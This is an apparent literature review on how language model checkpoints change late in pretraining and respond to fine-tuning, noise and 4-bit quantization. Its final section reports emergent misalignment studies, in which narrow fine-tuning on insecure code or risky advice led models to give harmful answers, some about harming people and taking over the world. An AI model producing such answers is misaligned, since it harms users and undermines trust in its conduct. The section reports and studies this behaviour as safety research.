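The first transition comes early because Pythia's learning rate stops rising after 1% of the run. The final phase is gradual and continues after the loss has flattened. OLMo 2 7B may be an exception, since its representations seemed to expand and compress further late in pretraining. Li and colleagues mention this only as a possibility, and ruling out chance would require testing a second run.

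The effective rank is also only loosely connected to what a model can do. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy on science questions barely changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Variance could therefore shift among a model's strongest directions without changing many of its answers.

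Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe how the representation of a document changes from layer to layer. They use two quantities:

$$u=\frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}},\qquad d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}.$$

The vector $\delta$ runs from the average token of other documents to the average token of this one, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens within the document. A large $u$ means the document is easy to tell apart from others, and $d_C$ is roughly the number of directions along which the document's tokens vary. Eight trained models all settled in one small region of the plane formed by $u$ and $d_C$, while most of 156 networks with random weights drifted away from it.

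Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through training. The share of documents' deep-layer states in the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority between steps 256 and 512, within the first 0.4% of the run. They used 19 checkpoints, each roughly twice as far into training as the one before, so only one or two were in the second half. They also defined the region by comparing trained models with untrained ones, so the diagram may not distinguish between two models that both work well.

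*Crosscoding Through Time* found a similar date with a cruder scan. It compared middle-layer activity across checkpoints of Pythia-1B to decide which ones to study, and found the main shift between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or about steps 60 to 1,900. Accuracy on grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% in the same period. When the multilingual model BLOOM was tested on Arabic, its performance levelled off at about 55 billion tokens, but its activity kept changing subtly until 341 billion. This is more evidence that a model can keep changing internally without an abrupt change in ability.

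### A jump in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden change that the loss does not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, and examined the text it generated over 600 training steps. Between steps 230 and 250, several measures changed together. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, while the average length of correct words began an S-shaped rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. They averaged the measures over five seeds, so the timing was not specific to one run.

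Hong and Hong also counted correct words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for events that follow a Poisson distribution. For correct words, it began near 1 and ended well below 1, while for incorrect words it did the opposite. They interpret this as the model moving from random to regular word use.

However, the same result can arise without any reorganization in how the model uses words. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the ratio is $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As the share of correct words rises from 5% to 80%, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.8. This calculation doesn't explain the brief disturbance at steps 230 to 250, though.

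All-or-nothing scoring may also have made the change look more abrupt. A word counts as correct only if every character is right, so steady progress on characters could look like a jump in words. Even if the jump is real, it happened when the model was just beginning to spell. That was 40% of the way through a very short run, but it corresponds to the very start of training in a model like Pythia.

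### The local learning coefficient

Flat directions in the space of weights provide another way to divide training into stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured them with the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

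$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\ln(1/\epsilon)\bigr)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants and $m$ has a much smaller effect than $\lambda$. Take a model with two weights whose loss is a round bowl, so that $\lambda=1$. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the volume 100-fold. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, $\lambda$ is ½ and the volume shrinks only tenfold. A lower coefficient means that there are more ways to change the weights without harm.

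Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead start from the checkpoint's weights $w^*$ and take a random walk that favours low loss and stays close to $w^*$. They then average how much the loss $\ell_n$ rises along the way:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl[\mathbb{E}_w[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\bigr].$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. The definition of $\lambda$ assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training is not a minimum, but keeping the walk close to the checkpoint still gave stable estimates.

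Each new stage began where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. This gave five stages in a two-layer model with about 3 million weights, trained on part of the Pile. The model learned common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer common sequences in the second. It formed heads that attend to the previous token in the third and induction heads in the fourth. Runs with other seeds had similar stages.

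The fifth stage is the most relevant to late training and the least understood. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the main developmental changes in this stage were not determined. The method also favours early stages, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for pauses on a logarithmic time axis. On that axis, a run as long as Pythia's would span about 17 doublings and its second half would take up only one, so a short pause late in training would be easy to miss.

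Late stages were clearer in a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. After it learned this, it went through two more stages in which the coefficient fell and the model specialized in the kind of data it trained on. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also reports stages in which the coefficient fell, which it calls collapse stages. In both studies, the researchers trained their own small models. Applying the method to late checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo would be a good test of whether large models also go through distinct stages once their loss is flat.

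### Do the changes recur with other seeds?

A change that comes from the training recipe should reappear when developers repeat the run with a different seed. The best resource for checking this is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds 45 runs to the original Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original models, this gives ten seeds per size. The team published about 7,000 checkpoints from the new runs.

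Runs of the same size generally reached similar scores, but often with different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. If models choose each of four options equally often, two runs with this kappa give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. A change on one question in one run is therefore weak evidence about what another run will do.

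One late change did recur, a fall in median accuracy over the ten seeds between steps 10,000 and 100,000. It occurred at every size except 410M and was largest in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this to earlier work on saturation, a decline that researchers attribute to a mismatch between a small model's short internal vectors and the output matrix that scores every possible token. They tested only every 10,000th step in this period, so the decline could have been gradual or sudden.

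They also looked for phases in the weights. For each checkpoint, they computed statistics such as the norm and variance of the weights, and fitted a five-state hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of the states. The table gives the average step of each transition and the spread across seeds, in thousands of steps. The 410M row leaves out two unstable runs.

| Model size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
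|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The last transition comes 66% to 80% of the way through training, at nearly the same step in every stable run of a given size. Repeated text can't be the cause, because all these models trained on the standard Pile, which doesn't run out before training ends. But such a late transition is probably not an abrupt change. If the weight statistics drift smoothly, a five-state model fitted to them will still divide the run into about five pieces. In the 14M model, the transitions are 33,000, 34,000 and 36,000 steps apart, as one would expect from dividing a smooth trend.

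The states also had little clear connection to ability. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. These counts explained 99% of the variation among the 410M models, but 3% to 75% at the other sizes. With ten runs and four independent counts, random numbers would explain 44% on average, so even the higher figures at the other sizes are weak evidence of a connection. The 410M result depends heavily on two runs that went wrong.

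Another of their measures is a better guide to late training. They trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each checkpoint's representations, and computed the angle between the classifiers for successive checkpoints. The angle was largest between roughly steps 1,000 and 10,000, then fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. The average over seeds showed no sign of a late reorganization.

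### Loss spikes in two runs

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had sudden drops in their scores during training. They were the only two of the 50 runs with loss spikes, and the only two whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Yao and colleagues probably studied the same runs when they found two 410M models whose subject-verb circuit expanded again during a loss spike.

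These changes in behaviour are real and persisted to the end of training, but the training loss was not flat when they happened. A researcher who had only seed 4 might wrongly conclude that 410M models regularly lose abilities late in training, when eight of the ten runs showed no such change.

It isn't clear whether larger models are more prone to these failures. Two of the ten 410M runs failed and none of the 40 smaller ones did, but two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would fall at the same size about 18% of the time. Weight statistics gave some warning, since both failed runs entered the third state too early, well before their scores fell. The warning is of limited practical use because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

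### Faulty files

A mislabelled file can look like a sudden change. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the published Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 has had the wrong contents since its first upload. It is the only checkpoint of that model exported through a different release process, and its weights seem to come from another run. The checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, so training went normally. Kishino and colleagues also left out one faulty 1B checkpoint, presumably this one.

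Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would show two large jumps at this point, one into the faulty file and one out of it. If the file does hold a model trained from another seed, its predictions could differ from its neighbours' by about ten times as much as neighbouring checkpoints normally differ late in training. Wang, Tang and Qi compare each checkpoint with the five before it and the fifth after it, so this file spoils seven of their 123 measuring points for Pythia-1B, all of which they removed.

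The Pythia-2.8B files have a different fault. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that, at each step, a widely copied version of the standard model is byte-for-byte identical to the model trained on text without near-duplicates. Using these files to measure the effect of removing near-duplicates would mean comparing a model with itself. The paper also cites a user's report that some early-step files are identical to one another. With such files, a model would seem to learn nothing for thousands of steps and then make all its progress at once.

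*Lagged Coupling* recommends computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every checkpoint and checking that no two steps share one. Checking that a file loads and has the right size would not catch these copies. The hash test would not have caught the Pythia-1B file, because its contents are wrong but unique. To catch a file like that, researchers need to compare the checkpoint at a suspected jump with the ones before and after it, as Arnold and colleagues did with their outliers. If the checkpoints before and after are close to each other and the one between them is far from both, the jump did not last, and the file needs checking.

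Loss records can have similar faults. According to Wang, Tang and Qi, the public loss record for Pythia-410M joins two runs at step 35,000, and where the runs overlap, their losses differ by up to 0.019 nats. That is nearly twice as much as Open-1B's loss fell in the last eighth of its training, so a small jump in a loss curve may only come from joining two records.

### Planned changes in OLMo

Developers sometimes change a model's behaviour deliberately at a step they chose in advance. Several of OLMo 2 1B's task scores did jump at the switch to mid-training, but the data and learning rate schedule changed at the same time, so the jump isn't evidence that small weight changes under a fixed recipe cause sudden shifts.

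Ashoff and Rodu studied how this switch affects the model's representations of words. They gave OLMo 2 1B 358 example sentences containing words with many meanings, such as "break" and "run", and compared how the representations clustered at 30 checkpoints. During the main stage, the clustering drifted away from the untrained model's, but inconsistently from one checkpoint to the next. In mid-training, the clustering was unlike the last main-stage checkpoint's while the learning rate was high, and settled as the rate fell to zero.

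This fits the idea that a lower learning rate damps fluctuations, but the data changed at the same time. Ai2's three mid-training runs saw the data in different orders. If they all change in the same way, data order can't be the cause, but that still wouldn't show whether the new data or the new schedule was. To find out, Ai2 would need two more runs, one that lowers the learning rate on the old data and one that introduces the new data at the old rate.

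Olmo 3's step count restarts at each training stage, which can cause a false alarm. Sorting the 7B model's checkpoints by step number alone would place all of mid-training within the first 4% of the run. The model would then seem to gain abilities very early, lose them abruptly, and take more than a million steps to recover them.

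## Equal loss, different response to later training or compression

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized set of text, and may then apply reinforcement learning or round the weights to fewer bits so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these steps changes the weights. Two checkpoints with the same loss can respond quite differently to the same change, and tests run before the change may not reveal the difference.

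The loss describes only the point where the weights are, while the effect of moving them depends on what surrounds that point. If a checkpoint's weights $\theta$ move by a small amount $\Delta$, then

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$, the Hessian, describes its curvature. Random movements go uphill and downhill equally often, so their average effect comes from the curvature term. Suppose two checkpoints both have a loss of 2.60, and the curvature along some direction is 1 for one and 10 for the other. Moving the weights 0.1 units in that direction raises the first loss by 0.005 nats and the second by 0.05.

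### Knowledge entropy and the learning of new facts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that late checkpoints learn new facts less well because they rely on fewer of the parts that store knowledge. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i c_i(x)\,v_i .$$

The memory vectors $v_i$ are rows of a weight matrix, and the coefficients $c_i(x)$ set how much of each vector the layer adds for the current token. Earlier research treats the memory vectors as where models store facts.

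Kim and colleagues computed knowledge entropy by running 2,000 training sequences through the model and averaging the absolute value of each coefficient over all tokens. They divided each average by the layer's total to get a share $p_i$, computed each layer's entropy $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, and added the entropies of all layers. A layer with four equally active vectors has an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

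Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of the first-generation OLMo 1B and 7B models, in every layer and most in the last. But the change was small. The 1B model's total stayed between about 143.3 and 143.9, and a drop of 0.6 spread over its 16 layers would mean about 4% fewer vectors in effective use.

Kim and colleagues then trained OLMo checkpoints further on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, into which they mixed 130 invented encyclopedia-style paragraphs. Of these, 70 appeared in ten different wordings and 60 appeared once. Afterwards they gave the model 1,950 unfinished sentences about the invented facts and recorded the log-probability of the correct endings. Acquisition is the percentage improvement in that figure. Forgetting is the percentage drop in average accuracy on six standard benchmarks. For the 1B model:

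| Starting step | Acquisition, learning rate 0.0004 | Forgetting, 0.0004 | Acquisition, 0.0001 | Forgetting, 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 369,000 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 554,000 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| 738,000 (final) | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher rate, the extra training reversed the order of the checkpoints. The checkpoint from halfway through pretraining fell from an average of about 62.7% on the benchmarks to 54.6%, while the final checkpoint fell from about 64.6% to 52.0%. The starting averages are worked out from the published rates.

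At the lower rate, the difference in acquisition nearly vanished, and the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one. But checkpoints with more pretraining still forgot more. Late checkpoints had last trained at a much reduced learning rate, so the experiment may have partly measured the disruption from returning to large updates. In another variant, with batches of 2,048 sequences, the final checkpoint collapsed, which Kim and colleagues attribute to too short a warm-up. The claim about forgetting is therefore better supported than the claim about learning new facts.

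Knowledge entropy correlated with acquisition at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96, but any two quantities that change steadily during training tend to correlate this strongly. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the entropy directly. In the final 1B checkpoint, they took the lower half of each layer's coefficients, ranked by average, and rescaled the weights that produce them. Each multiplier was $q$ times the layer's mean coefficient divided by the coefficient's own average, so with $q=1$ a coefficient at a quarter of the mean gets a multiplier of 4. With $q$ at 1 or above, the model generally learned more of the new facts and forgot less, and with $q$ at 0.5 it did worse on both.

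This is evidence that the spread of activity matters, but probably not that it explains most of the decline. The altered model still did worse than mid-training checkpoints with similar entropy, and the same alteration harmed checkpoints from steps 118,000 and 369,000. In Pythia-1.4B, knowledge entropy also fell, but acquisition did not decline late in training. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to Pythia's much shorter training.

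The mechanism Kim and colleagues propose also has a gap. They reason that the gradient for a memory vector is proportional to its coefficient, so new text keeps overwriting the most active vectors. But they trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, and this division should cancel much of the imbalance.

### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

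Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the same reversal with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations labelled with human preferences, and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, scores had risen with every increase in pretraining. Afterward, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. It scored roughly the same as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

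Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only 2–3%. They saw it in OLMo-1B when they fine-tuned checkpoints trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, using two instruction datasets. When they taught the model to handle images, its score on the image task did not fall, but some of its older abilities got worse. In the 7B OLMo models, they saw no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens.

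The public checkpoints come from a single run, so a later checkpoint has both seen more text and trained at a lower learning rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. Then they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity (the exponential of the loss). As the budget grew, perplexity after noise first fell and then rose, because the added damage eventually outweighed the gain from extra training. With larger noise, the rise began at a smaller budget.

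Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Tuning the learning rate for each model removed the problem on some tasks, because a longer-trained model can avoid damage on tasks where it does well with smaller updates.

They also proved the effect in a simple network that multiplies two $d\times d$ matrices and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$-th feature and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by at least

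$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n .$$

Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ of loss, but the noise then adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. If $2d\gamma^2=0.1$, a feature of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 and adds 0.05, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 and adds 0.005, so the network would have been more robust without it. In this picture, late training adds mostly weak features, which would help a model that is left unchanged but harm one that developers later modify. Real transformers are far from linear, so the theorem shows that the effect can happen but doesn't predict its size.

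Model size probably matters. OLMo-1B at 2.5 trillion tokens has been trained on about 2,500 tokens per weight, and OLMo-7B at 3 trillion on only about 430. Springer's 30-million-weight models were trained on up to about 4,300. If the turning point depends on this ratio, the largest Pythia models, at 25 to 100 tokens per weight, would be far from it.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same Anthropic-HH data. Later checkpoints had steadily lower loss on that kind of text, but on a different set of conversations the loss levelled off or rose slightly with longer pretraining. In direct comparisons, chat responses from models tuned from late checkpoints were preferred about half the time over those from the model tuned from the final checkpoint, so users would have noticed little difference. Kim's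 forgetting figures agree with Springer's result but come from the same model family.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues tested whether developers can prevent the problem. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with methods that favour flat regions of the loss, including larger learning rates and a shorter final period of lowering the rate. These models forgot up to 80% less after fine-tuning. Briefly training an existing OLMo-2-1B checkpoint with such methods reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. This supports curvature as the cause, but it is not an independent replication because the paper shares three authors with the overtraining study.

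### Differences that appear only after further training

The OLMo-1B checkpoints that Springer and colleagues compared were 700 billion tokens apart, more than two Pythia runs. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found an effect at a much smaller distance. They started six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint that differed only in the next 500 million tokens of pretraining, about a quarter of the distance between consecutive late Pythia checkpoints. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general capability.

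The next stage of training was also identical, yet the branches ended up very different. This happened with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should report what a model trained on last, along with its scores. Their experiment is much better controlled than a comparison of public checkpoints, because the six branches share all their earlier history. But the branches trained on different kinds of text, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the data, not drift under a constant recipe.

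Results from Olmo 3 also support this, though the comparison is less controlled. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used a set of simple tests to identify the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens as one that generalized well. After the same training on mathematics, it scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while the checkpoint at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. It also did better than the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. The commonly used versions of GPQA have 198 or 448 questions, so a gap of 6.5 points is between 1.4 and 2.1 standard errors if the two models' answers are independent. The finding is more credible because the checkpoint was chosen using separate tests than it would be if the checkpoint had been chosen for its GPQA score.

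A model that scores higher before reinforcement learning can end up worse after it. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3B coding model for between one and almost six passes through the data, then applied reinforcement learning to each version. Longer fine-tuning led to worse final results, with the chance of solving a problem in ten attempts falling from 0.806 to 0.481. Versions that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score lower afterward. Their explanation is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question, and a model that always gives the same answer provides nothing to compare. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws on similar findings to argue for judging a checkpoint by how well it could perform after further training instead of by its current accuracy.

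When base models differ widely, ordinary tests can predict how they will rank after fine-tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models from different families or sizes the same fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens. They then scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and three separate tests of the base models had put them in that order. With only three models, a random ranking would be right one time in six. Neighbouring checkpoints differ much less than these models, and *The Magic Correlations* reports that how reliably pretraining results carry over to fine-tuned models varies dramatically.

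### Choosing a checkpoint by perturbing it

If fragility decides how well a checkpoint survives later training, developers could measure it by adding noise to the weights instead of running the later stages. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) did this for 72 language models with 30 to 600 million weights, finding the amount of noise that raises each model's loss on held-out text by a fixed 0.05 or 0.1 nats. It also computed a margin-to-spread ratio for each model from the tokens that the model predicts correctly without noise. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 across all models and 0.87 to 0.93 among models trained with the same optimizer. Robustness to noise therefore seems to be predictable without adding any. These correlations do not show whether the more robust of two equally good checkpoints also ends up better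 after fine-tuning.

A random change to the weights can also improve a model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines solution density as the chance that a random perturbation of the weights raises a task score by some margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this density rose with model size, and a perturbation usually helped on some tasks while harming others. Trying random perturbations and keeping the best ones was a workable substitute for fine-tuning.

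*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) checked how many of these improvements are real. It drew 300 perturbations at several noise sizes, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions, and tested them on another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it found improvements that held on the second set in 12 of 18 models. On average, only 20% of the selected perturbations still helped on the second set. The rest had probably scored well by luck, so a developer who ranks checkpoints by solution density needs a second set of questions.

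Density and robustness of the loss measure different things. Many small weight changes around a checkpoint could improve its mathematics, yet the checkpoint could still lose a lot of general ability during fine-tuning. The models in *Neural Thickets* also differ in size, so the rise in density with scale does not predict how density changes as one model trains for longer. Taking both measurements on checkpoints from one run, then putting each checkpoint through the same later training or compression, would show which measure better predicts how a checkpoint responds.

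### Rounding to four bits

To save memory, developers often compress a trained model by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize*, one user reported that 4-bit rounding did about four times as much damage to the final Pythia-160M checkpoint as to an earlier one of equal quality. The effect did not appear in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The user tested three model families on a single consumer graphics card and called the result a correlation, "not a universal law".

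A reply in the same thread tested the claim on the original Pythia-160M and two PolyPythias runs, one with a different data order and one with different starting weights. It measured how much the loss rose after rounding every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values, and after using NF4, a common 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values.

| Pythia-160M run | Simple rounding, step 84,000 | Simple rounding, final step | NF4, step 84,000 | NF4, final step |
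|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 2.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Different data order | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Different starting weights | 0.26 | 1.49 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Compression harmed the final checkpoint more than the earlier one in every run. Under simple rounding, the harm was 1.7 to 6.8 times as large, but under NF4 the difference was too small to be statistically clear in any single run. These figures come from only 20 short texts. The reply also found that, on a sample of Wikipedia text, the unrounded final checkpoint was worse than the earlier one in all three runs, by 0.06 to 0.14 nats, which undermines the idea that the checkpoints were otherwise equal. This is consistent with the late decline in accuracy that van der Wal and colleagues saw in the smaller Pythia models.

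A few unusually large weights might explain why the rounding method matters so much. The simple method spaces its possible values according to the largest weight in each row. If that weight is 0.35, the values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.04 rounds to 0.05. If the largest weight grows to 0.7, the spacing doubles to 0.1 and the 0.04 weight rounds to zero. NF4 limits the harm by setting the spacing separately for each small block of weights, so a large weight affects fewer others. Merrill found that the gap between the largest weights and the rest widened during the training of OLMo 7B, but nobody in the thread checked for this in Pythia-160M.

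The number of training tokens per weight can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight and TinyLlama on about 2,700, yet only Pythia-160M became fragile.

### Sensitivity without new behaviour

Fine-tuning, random noise and rounding all move the weights away from where pretraining left them, and in most of these experiments later checkpoints tolerated the move less well. This seems to have two causes. First, as developers lower the learning rate, the weights settle into narrower parts of the loss surface, where a large update does more harm. That fits the shrinking gap at Kim's lower learning rate and the benefit that Watts and colleagues got from annealing for a shorter time. Second, the length of training seems to matter in itself, since Springer's small models grew more fragile with larger token budgets even though every run ended at a learning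 rate of zero.

Neither cause requires the model to behave differently. A model can become more fragile while computing exactly the same function. Suppose an output is the product of two weights. If both weights are 1, adding 0.1 to the second changes the output by 0.1. If the weights are 4 and 0.25, the output is still 1, but adding 0.1 to the second changes it by 0.4. Attention heads allow the same kind of rescaling, so greater sensitivity to noise of a fixed size is not evidence that the unmodified model behaves differently. The overtraining, knowledge entropy and rounding results therefore do not count as qualitative shifts between pretraining checkpoints. Users see these effects only after a developer modifies the model.

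The six branches of Lu and colleagues are harder to classify. They were trained on different text, so they may already have behaved differently on kinds of input that the benchmarks left out, and the later training could have amplified that difference. Measuring the KL divergence between the branches on a wide range of prompts before the last stage would help to classify them. If the branches that later move furthest apart were already far apart on particular kinds of prompt, the benchmarks missed an existing difference in behaviour, whereas if their predictions were nearly identical on all the prompts, only their response to training differed.

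## Behaviour shifts during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour as well as its robustness to changes in its weights. Training on a few thousand examples of one kind can alter a model's answers to unrelated questions. This makes fine-tuning a useful comparison for late pretraining. Fine-tuning examples push the weights in one chosen direction, while a late pretraining step makes small corrections for every kind of text at once. A small push in a chosen direction can clearly produce a qualitative shift in behaviour, but there is much less evidence that the undirected movement at the end of pretraining can do so too.

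### Emergent misalignment from about 19,000 numbers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some about harming people and taking over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow fine-tuning produces broadly bad behaviour.

It can take very few trained numbers. Many of these experiments use a LoRA adapter, a cheap form of fine-tuning in which the developer freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each weight matrix $W$ that the adapter changes. The model then uses

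$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, $A$ and $B$ are single vectors. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, one matrix in each feed-forward layer has 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns. A rank-1 adapter on it trains 18,944 numbers, roughly one for every 750,000 weights in the model. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter.

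Training only a few parameters can still change a model's weights a lot. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used a scaling factor of 256 to match the earlier setup, so a value of 0.001 in the product $BA$ changes the corresponding weight by 0.256.

Broad misalignment can decrease as the adapter gets larger. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code, and found that broad misalignment fell close to zero as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64, even though the models wrote more insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, the misaligned share fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. One possible explanation is that a single direction can't encode a rule as specific as "write insecure code when asked for code", so training makes a cruder change that affects all of the model's behaviour.

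### Where the change falls

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning, together with a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's vector. To look for the same turn, Rao and colleagues compared the vector $v$ at each step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$\cos\bigl(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\bigr).$$

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. Qwen2.5-14B was trained on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested with eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times.

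The replication reproduced the misalignment but not its link to a turn in the adapter. The measure of turning spiked once, near step 200 of the first phase, which did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. This evidence against the link is a little weaker than it sounds, because the written comparison takes the spike from rank-1 runs and the misalignment rates from runs with a larger adapter. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a sudden turn in the weights as a sign of a sudden change in behaviour.

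Rao and colleagues nearly reported a false transition themselves. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked when misalignment appeared during fine-tuning in 12 open models of up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved a checkpoint every few steps, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.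 In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the secure copy stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

The onset probably came before the 93% point. Schreiber and Goldstein dated it by the first statistically significant difference, measured on 720 answers per checkpoint, so they would have missed a small early effect. The timing also depends on the subject of the training data. When they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task.

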